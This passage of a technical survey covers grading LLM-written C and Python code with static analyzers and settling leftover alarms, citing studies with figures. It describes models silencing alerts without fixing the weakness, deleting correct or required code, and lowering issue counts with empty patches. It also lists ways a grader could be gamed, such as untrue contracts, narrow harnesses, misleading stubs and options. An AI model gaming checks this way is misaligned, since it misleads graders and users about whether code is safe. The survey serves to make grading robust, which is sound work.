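Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of giving a model the analyzer's findings. In Steering, Semgrep checks the unfinished program after each line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Comment works similarly but puts the alert in a code comment. The other two are versions of FDSP, an existing method in which the model repairs a finished program for up to five rounds. One version uses Bandit's findings and the other uses Semgrep's.

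The researchers measured security independently of these analyzers, on three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and analyzers rarely flag the solutions. The researchers also took 84 web applications from BaxBench and attacked each one while it ran. On RiskyPy, the benchmark in the earlier ranking example, a language model judged security.

On RiskyPy, all four methods significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts for all three models, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two of the 12 combinations of model and method. Both were with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which gained 12 points with Steering and 14 with the Bandit version of FDSP. It also gained 11 points when it criticized and revised its own code without an analyzer, so much of the improvement may not depend on the alerts.

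The table shows the effect of Steering on RiskyPy.

| Model | Feedback | Works | Works and has no alert | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | none | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 82.6% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Steering | 62.6% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | none | 72.6% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
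| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Steering | 57.5% | 39.7% | 28.8% |

Without feedback, a score based on alerts is too low for every model. With Steering, it is too high for both Qwen models. At least 13.7% of the programs Qwen2.5-72B writes with Steering work and raise no alert but are insecure. Steering also moves DeepSeek from the lowest alert-based score to the highest, so comparing models is unfair if only some have seen the analyzer's reports.

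On the other two benchmarks, no method significantly raised the share of programs that were both working and secure. On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, which left the models little to act on.

### What happened to individual alerts

Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written under Steering with the one the same model had written for the same task without feedback. They then put each case in which a Semgrep rule interrupted the model into one of five classes. These are the shares over all three benchmarks:

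| Outcome | Meaning | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | alert gone, and an insecure program is now secure and works | 18.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Silenced | alert gone and the program works, but it is still insecure | 7.9% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Broke | the program worked without feedback and no longer does | 9.0% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Did nothing | alert remains, or the program was already secure without feedback | 62.1% | 63.8% | 56.6% |
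| Already broken | the program did not work without feedback either | 2.8% | 9.4% | 11.3% |

When a model silences an alert but the program is labeled insecure, the model may have rewritten the weakness in a form that the rule does not match. The label does not prove this, because the program may be insecure for an unrelated reason.

The "broke" class probably understates the damage to correct code. The researchers assigned the first class that applied and checked "did nothing" before "broke", so a program that was secure without feedback and that Steering broke counts as "did nothing". The totals suggest that this happened often. On BaxBench, the number of working DeepSeek programs fell by 45 over three runs, from 166 to 121, but only 32 DeepSeek cases across all three benchmarks are in the "broke" class.

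Results also depended on the kind of fix. One rule requires a safer library for reading XML files, which usually means replacing one component with another. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 cases and broke two. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

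### When an alert contradicts the task

The web applications in BaxBench must accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep has a rule against the network setting that allows this. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where a warning from this rule had interrupted them and the program they wrote without feedback had worked.

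The change even made some programs look more secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the attacks broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, and an attack cannot succeed against a server it cannot reach.

Models sometimes kept behaviour that the analyzer flagged. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, which another rule flags. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of these cases.

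False alerts were common even when they did not contradict the task. On RiskyPy, the judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as secure, depending on the model. Developers often ignore false alerts, which leaves their code intact. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them was not enough.

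### What would be different with Eva

Semgrep and Bandit compare code with patterns of known weaknesses, so a model can clear an alert by writing the same weakness differently. This does not work with Eva if the starting conditions and correctness options are fixed, because Eva then raises at least one alarm whenever some execution can produce an error of a kind it checks for.

Feedback therefore cannot raise the pass rate above the true share of error-free programs. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are error-free, and feedback lowers the false-fail rate from 50% to 10% without fixing any errors. The pass rate rises from 40% to 72%, and could reach at most 80%. This limit did not apply to the alert-based scores of the two Qwen models.

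The pressure to change correct code would remain, because Eva also raises false alarms. For instance, a model might write a correct program that keeps its records in a linked list, and Eva might report a possible use of freed memory. To get rid of the alarm, the model could store the records in a fixed array instead:

```c
if (count < 100)
    items[count++] = x;
```

Eva can prove this version safe, and the proof is correct. But the program now silently discards the 101st record, and no test with fewer than 101 records would reveal this. Unlike the equivalent rewrites described earlier, this one changes what the program does.

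A model can easily turn the condition in an Eva alarm, such as `y < 201`, into a check, but alarms about linked lists require deeper changes. If the results for Python are a guide, weaker models would break more programs when they try to remove these linked-list alarms, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Repairing C programs from analyzer reports

No published study yet appears to have given models alarms from Eva, Astrée or IKOS and measured the effect on correct programs. The closest methods use other verification tools. In *A New Era in Software Security* (2023), a language model repairs C code using ESBMC, which searches for errors in all executions up to a chosen length. The model receives the code and the reported violation, and the process repeats until ESBMC verifies the program. Such a tool can show how the program fails, so its reports are less likely to make a model change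 correct code. MathWorks' *Turning AI Coding Agents into Trusted Verification Engineers with Polyspace Agentic Toolkit* describes a similar loop with a commercial tool, in which agents analyze C and C++ code with Polyspace, fix it, and analyze it again.

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) studied repair with Infer, an unsound analyzer from Meta. Four older models wrote 356 short C programs. Infer reported nothing on 328 of them, but only 201 of the 356 passed all their functional tests. So at least 127 programs failed a functional test even though Infer reported nothing on them.

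Infer raised 44 reports on the other 28 programs. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found five false. Each of the four models then tried to repair all 28 programs, including those with false reports, in up to six rounds.

| | Reports | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| After repair, all four models together | 42 | 41 | 98% |

The repairs removed 131 reports, left 39 and caused 3 new ones. Six more were not counted because the revised programs no longer compiled. Of the 39 reports left after repair, one was true and 38 were false. Only five of the original reports were false, and each of four models faced them once, so they can account for at most 20 of the 38. In at least 18 cases, then, a model must have fixed a real problem that Infer continued to report.

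Feedback can thus make the remaining reports much weaker evidence of an error. The score correction described earlier depends on g, the share of failing programs that are actually error-free. If a grader estimated g from programs written without feedback and applied it to repaired ones, the corrected score would probably be too low.

These counts do not show whether the repaired programs still worked as intended. On Java code, the agent in *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) produced plausible fixes for 96.8% of SonarQube warnings, but its rate of correct fixes was 86.3%.

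A model can also get a good score by doing very little. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to open-source C projects. Each model had one attempt per change and saw no analyzer feedback. The researchers checked the code with Clang's static analyzer, which is not sound, and then inspected each patch by hand. The last column totals the results for the eight projects.

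| Author | Issues found | Empty or partial patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 61 | 0 | reference |
| GPT-4o | 159 | 0 | 69 |
| Ministral3 | 188 | 7 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 53 | 44 | 48 |

Qwen3-Coder's code had fewer issues than the human developers' code, partly because 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete. It also produced no patch for 14 of the changes because the files were too large for the researchers' computer. A model that revises its code until the alarms disappear could likewise reduce its issue count by deleting the code that causes them.

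### What the grader has to control

A sound analyzer's proof depends on the assumptions it is given about the program's environment. If a model can change those assumptions, it can remove a true alarm without fixing the error, so the grader has to set them itself.

| Input | How a bad choice hides an error | What the grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point and starting values | a driver that passes only arrays of ten cells does not test longer ones | write the driver before seeing the program |
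| Stubs | a stub for a sensor that always returns 1 hides a division by a reading of 0 | supply all stubs and reject calls to any other missing function |
| Contracts | an untrue statement about a function's result removes later alarms | remove the submission's contracts or require proof of every clause |
| Correctness options | `-eva-use-spec f` makes Eva rely on the contract of `f` and skip its code | fix the options and run the final analysis itself |

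The driver is a particular risk because models can write drivers too. When Li and colleagues loosened the limits on model-written drivers for EVIDENT, the system missed real bugs.

Contracts can mislead Eva even when it has the function's code:

```c
/*@ ensures \result > 0; */
int scale(int x) { return x; }

int f(int x) { return 100 / scale(x); }
```

If `x` can be any integer, Eva cannot prove that the result of `scale` is positive, so it marks the contract's claim as unknown. It then continues with only the positive results, as Bühler and colleagues explain, so it raises no alarm at the division. The program still crashes when `x` is 0. The unknown claim appears in the log but not in Eva's closing summary, which counts only assertions and preconditions.

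Options that sound harmless can have a similar effect. By default, Eva treats fixed numerical memory addresses as invalid. Programs that communicate with hardware may need the option `-absolute-valid-range`, which declares a range of these addresses valid. If the range is too wide, Eva accepts stray accesses that should raise an alarm.

The grader can let a model choose precision options and add hints such as `loop unroll`, as long as every model has the same opportunity.

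The audit options described earlier help enforce this division. Adding a hint to the source code causes an error in `-audit-check` because it changes the file's checksum, but changing a precision option does not. Bühler and colleagues warn that the audit file does not record some changes that other plug-ins make to the code. An audit can also show only whether a stub or contract has changed, not whether it is accurate.

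### How far a score favours code written for the analyzer

Theory and examples show that a sound analyzer can give equivalent programs different verdicts. Lunghi and colleagues show that models change working code in response to false alerts from pattern-matching tools, at least for three models writing Python. A model with access to Eva's reports would presumably outscore an equally good one without them, but no one appears to have measured the difference.

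How large the advantage can be depends on the kind of program. If feedback only removes false alarms, the pass rate can rise by at most s × f, where s is the share of error-free programs and f is the false-fail rate. For short functions like those in Juliet, where Eva's false-fail rate was 3.3%, the rise is at most about three percentage points. For complete command-line tools, where analyzers left nearly all correct programs unproved, it could account for almost the whole score.

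A direct test would give the same models the same C tasks with and without Eva's alarms, keeping the driver and options fixed. Hidden functional tests would show whether the revised programs still work, and independent ground truth would show how many in each group are error-free. If Eva's pass rate rose while the share of error-free programs stayed the same, the increase would come from code that suits Eva better. Training a model with the analyzer's score as a reward might have the same effect, even if the model never received a report during grading. Lunghi and colleagues did not test this, because their methods changed only the models' inputs.

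## Settling whether a remaining alarm is real

Some alarms remain even after the most precise analysis a grader can practically run. The grader can then look for an input that triggers the error, try to prove the operation safe by other means, or ask a model or a person to judge. Li and colleagues point out that one failing execution is enough to confirm an error, but dismissing an alarm requires ruling out every failing execution. Likewise, one confirmed error shows that a program is faulty, but the program is safe only if all its alarms are false.

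| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Grading error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing input | the program and candidate inputs | a run that commits the error, or nothing | fails a correct program if the input breaks the task's rules |
| Deductive proof | the alarm's condition, the code and contracts | a proof, or no answer | passes a faulty program if the proof rests on an untrue assumption |
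| Analysis of a small part | some of the code and a program that calls it | a clean report, or an alarm | passes a faulty program if the calling program leaves out real cases |
| Model's judgment | the alarm and the code | an opinion | both kinds |
| Human review | the alarm and the code | an opinion | both kinds |

### A concrete failing input

Li and colleagues describe a real bug in an Android audio driver. This is a simplified version, in which `value` holds 128 numbers that an attacker controls:

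```c
int items[16];

int put(const long *value) {
    if (value[0] > 16)
        return -1;
    int n = value[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = value[i];
    return 0;
}
```

`n` can exceed 16 despite the check, because `value[0]` is a 64-bit number and `n` has only 32 bits. If `value[0]` is -4294967279, it passes the check, and the conversion to 32 bits turns it into 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, which does not exist. Anyone can rerun the program with this input and confirm the error.

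The run has to detect the error, because a write just past an array often causes no crash. Compilers such as GCC and Clang can add checks that stop the program at many such errors. The task must also allow the input. Calling the earlier function `last` with a null pointer makes it crash, but that doesn't count against the function if callers must pass a real array.

If a search finds no failing input, the alarm remains unresolved. About a quarter of all 64-bit values for `value[0]` trigger the driver bug, but a test generator that only tried the normal range of 0 to 16 would never find it. A grader that treated an unsuccessful search as proof of safety would pass this function.

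### A deductive proof with model-written contracts

Frama-C's WP plug-in can sometimes prove a condition that Eva could not. It needs contracts, however, because it examines each function separately and knows about the functions it calls only what their contracts state. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, use an example like this:

```c
int id(int x) { return x; }

void one(void) {
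    int x = id(1);
    int y = 1 / x;
}

void zero(void) { id(0); }
```

RTE adds the assertion `x != 0` before the division. WP cannot prove it until someone gives `id` a contract stating that its result equals its argument. A careless author might also add a precondition that the argument is nonzero. WP could not then prove that precondition at the harmless call `id(0)`, which would create a new false alarm.

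Their system, Preguss, has a language model write the contracts. Preguss collects assertions from Eva or RTE and starts with the functions that call no others. If WP cannot prove an assertion, the model receives the unproved formula, the function containing it, and the functions that function calls. The model can write preconditions and loop invariants for the containing function, but only postconditions and loop invariants for the functions it calls. This restriction helps prevent mistakes like the extra precondition on `id`.

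WP then checks the new clauses, and Preguss deletes those that WP can't prove. Otherwise, the model could write the loop invariant `false`, from which WP could prove anything inside the loop. Preguss keeps unproved preconditions, and WP has to prove them wherever the program calls the function. If an assertion is still unproved after two rounds, Preguss lists it for human review, assumes it holds, and continues.

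The result is a proof that the program has none of the errors checked, provided that every assertion on the list holds. If the list is not empty, a grader has to treat whether the program has any of these errors as unresolved.

Preguss proved 46 of 51 small programs in at least one of three runs, with an average success rate of 80%. An earlier system, AutoSpec, proved 17, or 22 when it also received RTE's assertions. But Wang and colleagues note that Eva alone can prove all 51 programs free of run-time errors. The experiment therefore tests how well a model writes contracts but gives no evidence about alarms that remain after Eva runs.

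The tests on larger programs are more informative, but only one of them started from Eva's alarms. The checks in this table include preconditions at function calls.

| Program | Lines | Assertions from | Checks proved, over three runs | Contract changes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki, encryption module | 544 | RTE | 162 to 181 of 182 | 8 to 15 |
| X509-parser, one module | 1,199 | RTE | 148 to 153 of 174 | 39 to 41 |
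| SAMCODE, spacecraft control | 1,280 | Eva | 116 to 121 of 133 | 34 to 59 |
| Atomthreads, kernel module | 1,451 | RTE | 252 to 258 of 328 | not finished in five person-days |

No run proved every check in any of the four programs, so a grader that required a complete automatic proof would have failed all four. SAMCODE's developers confirmed that six of its unproved checks were real errors. Most of the changes to Contiki supplied missing contracts for library functions such as `memcpy`. Atomthreads uses linked lists, which hindered Preguss as much as they hinder Eva. The runs used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so a current model might prove more.

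Short programs can also be hard to verify. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents another system for writing contracts, reports proofs for about 90% of the targets in each of its real-world programs. On SV-COMP programs averaging 28 lines, it reports proofs for only 138 of 269 targets, because proving these depends mainly on finding the right loop invariants.

Contracts also have to list every variable that a function may change, because an omission can hide errors. *AutoFraming* (2026) tested these lists separately and found Preguss's lists adequate for 28 of 84 functions, compared with 77 or 78 for its own method. A grader should therefore require WP to prove the lists as well.

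### Why a high proof rate can mislead

The share of formulas that WP proves is weak evidence of whether a program is safe. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* compared annotations from a rule-based script, RTE and three language models. The researchers used 355 of the 506 C programs in the CASP dataset, after removing empty and incomplete files. Each model wrote its annotations in one attempt, and WP tried to prove them with four automatic provers. The table gives the average share of formulas proved in each run and the timeouts for two of the provers.

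| Source of annotations | Formulas proved | Runs per prover | Timeouts, Alt-Ergo | Timeouts, CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE or the script | 99% | 111 to 115 | 6 | 0 |
| The other of these two | 72% to 73% | 203 to 207 | 278 or 366 | 27 or 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% to 95% | 145 to 149 | 130 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% to 82% | 173 to 177 | 272 | 8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 83% | 132 to 134 | 92 | 0 |

The published tables are inconsistent for the first two rows. The summary lists the 99% under RTE, but the detailed tables list the matching runs under the script. The timeout counts for the second row also differ between tables.

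Even without this problem, the rates would not show which source is best for grading. Each source wrote its own annotations, and some of the models' annotations were trivially true, which makes them easy to prove but useless. The number of runs also varies, so the averages cover different sets of files. To settle alarms, a grader should set the list of conditions in advance and require a proof of every one.

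The choice of prover matters. On GPT-5.2's annotations, Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times and CVC4 only 8 times. If the provers are sound, a grader can safely try several and accept a proof from any of them.

### A more precise analysis of a small part

Eva may be able to analyze a few functions at its highest precision when the whole program would take too long. This requires a harness, a starting function like the one that called `last`. In EVIDENT, Li and colleagues' system for checking warnings about Android drivers, a language model writes the harness. EVIDENT then runs Eva at precision level 1 and, if that run finishes, again at level 11. It dismisses a warning only if Eva rules out the reported error and the harness passes several checks.

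The checks are necessary because Eva analyzes only the cases that the harness creates. For the audio driver, a model might write:

```c
value[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
put(value);
```

This is the normal range, but it excludes the negative numbers that cause the error. In the harness, `n` is at most 16 and the last write goes to `items[15]`, so Eva correctly reports no alarm, but the driver still has the bug. If `value[0]` can be any `long`, the range of `n` after the conversion includes values above 16, and the alarm remains.

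EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their types. It also checks for less obvious mistakes, all of which occurred in harnesses that models wrote:

| Mistake in the harness | Why a bug can disappear | What EVIDENT checks |
|---|---|---|
| A test rejects large values before the driver call | dangerous values never reach the driver | each input still has its full range on entry to the driver |
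| An object has the wrong memory layout | Eva finds a definite error early and stops | Eva reaches the flagged operation |
| A function pointer is null | execution skips part of the reported path | no step on the path is unreachable if a later one is reachable |

If a check fails, the model can revise the harness. If it cannot fix the problem, the warning stays open.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from two other analyzers, SUTURE and CodeQL. Forty were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. With each of four models, EVIDENT removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. The table compares variants and rival methods, all using GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier system for filtering warnings, and Codex is a general coding agent.

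| Method | Who decides | False alarms removed, of 160 | Bugs removed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | Eva | 102 | 0 |
| Model chooses input values, no checks | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full-range inputs, no checks | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results | model | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | model | 123 | 11 |

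Letting the model choose the inputs removed more false alarms, but it also hid nine bugs. In eight of these cases the model had chosen too narrow a range.

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, which is encouraging, but with so few bugs a true miss rate of up to about 7% is still plausible. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model, so EVIDENT may do worse on new warnings. The checks cover only some mistakes. For example, a harness fixes which pointers lead to which objects, so it could hide an error that occurs only when two pointers share an address.

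With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. In 22 cases, the code contained the facts needed to rule out the error, but Eva could not use them. In 21, EVIDENT had replaced a function with a simplified model that left out something important. In nine, the harness skipped a check that the real caller performs.

A clean report on a harness should count as proof in grading only if the harness covers every state in which the program can call these functions. One way to show this is to write the harness's assumptions as preconditions and have Eva or WP prove them at each call.

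### A model's judgment

Models that judged warnings directly removed more false alarms than EVIDENT and were more accurate overall, at 73% to 76.5% compared with 71%. But overall accuracy can hide missed bugs, because only a fifth of the warnings were bugs. If each warning were the only alarm on a separate program, BugLens would pass 141 programs, of which 14 would be faulty. EVIDENT would pass 102, all of them error-free.

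When given Eva's results, the model still dismissed four real bugs that Eva had reported, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about C's integers. If a grader lets a model overrule Eva, a pass no longer proves that a program is error-free, so the observed pass rate is no longer a lower limit on the share of error-free programs.

In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), false assurances from an analyzer misled models more than false alarms did. The study gave models C and C++ functions in two versions, one with a security bug and one with the bug fixed, along with notes from an analyzer. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a check was present or missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the share of bugs that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about the fixed versions did not significantly lower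 accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check reported missing and found it.

The same model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could detect most false assurances but often did not check them unless asked. Showing it the refuted claims before it judged the code raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved less, and the change was not statistically significant.

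With separate verification, the model also rejected 45% of the true statements that a function failed to guarantee something. A grader that accepted these rejections could dismiss many true alarms.

Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and used their own simple analyzer, so their figures do not apply directly to Eva. Still, if a wrong stub makes Eva report an unsafe operation as safe, a model that reads the report may well accept that result.

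A model's opinion is still useful for deciding where to look first. Models can also propose inputs, contracts and harnesses, because others can check these without trusting the model.

### Human review

A reviewer can use information that no analyzer has, such as what the task's author meant by an unclear requirement. But people make the same mistakes as models. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review both missed the bug in the audio driver, where the check looks convincing unless the reader notices the type of `value[0]`. Experts can also disagree, as the two in the study by Lunghi and colleagues often did.

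Proved contracts can make a review easier. In SAMCODE, the spacecraft program, one function reads sensor data into an array:

```c
GetUartData(30, address, data);
if (data[0] == 0xEB) { /* use the data */ }
```

Eva could not rule out that `data[0]` was uninitialized. Preguss had proved that `GetUartData` fills the array whenever it returns 1. To confirm that the alarm was real, a reviewer then only had to see that the function can also return 0 and that the caller ignores the result.

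A review is more reliable if the reviewer has to leave evidence. The reviewer should supply a failing input to call an alarm true, or write down the reason it is false as an assertion or contract and try to prove it with Eva or WP. If the reviewer can do neither, two people can judge the program independently.

### A worked procedure for 100 programs

Suppose a model writes 300 programs. Eva proves 200 of them free of run-time errors and raises alarms on the other 100. The grader now tries to settle these 100, with the following invented results:

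| After this step | Proved safe | Shown faulty | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Search for failing inputs | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| More precise analysis, of whole programs or small parts | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| Proof of the remaining conditions with WP | 35 | 25 | 40 |

A program moves to "proved safe" only when the grader has settled all its alarms. If Eva rules out two alarms and WP cannot prove the third, the program stays open. Settling every alarm is especially important because WP may assume an earlier assertion when it proves a later one, so several proofs can depend on a single unproved assertion.

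The grader can now pass 235 of the 300 programs, or 78%, up from 67%. The 40 open programs still fail. If all 40 are faulty, the original analysis failed 35 of 235 error-free programs because of false alarms, a false-fail rate of 15%. If all 40 are error-free, it failed 75 of 275, or 27%.

To narrow this down, the grader draws 20 of the 40 open programs at random for human review. Suppose the reviewers find that 12 are error-free and 8 are faulty. The estimate for all 40 is then 24 error-free programs, and the totals are:

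- error-free programs with alarms: 35 + 24 = 59
- all error-free programs: 200 + 59 = 259
- false-fail rate of the original analysis: 59/259 = 23%
- false-fail rate after the procedure: 24/259 = 9%

Based on the sample, the 95% interval for the number of error-free programs among the 40 is 17 to 30. This puts the original false-fail rate between 21% and 25% and the final rate between 7% and 11%. Reviewing 20 programs drawn from all 100 would have been much less precise, with a standard error of about 10 programs instead of 3, because the reviewers would have spent much of their time on programs that a tool could have settled.

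The reviewers can be wrong too. If they had overlooked the errors in two of the eight faulty programs, they would have counted 14 of the 20 as error-free. The estimate of the original false-fail rate would have risen only from 23% to 24%, because the classification of 60 of the 100 programs did not depend on their judgment.
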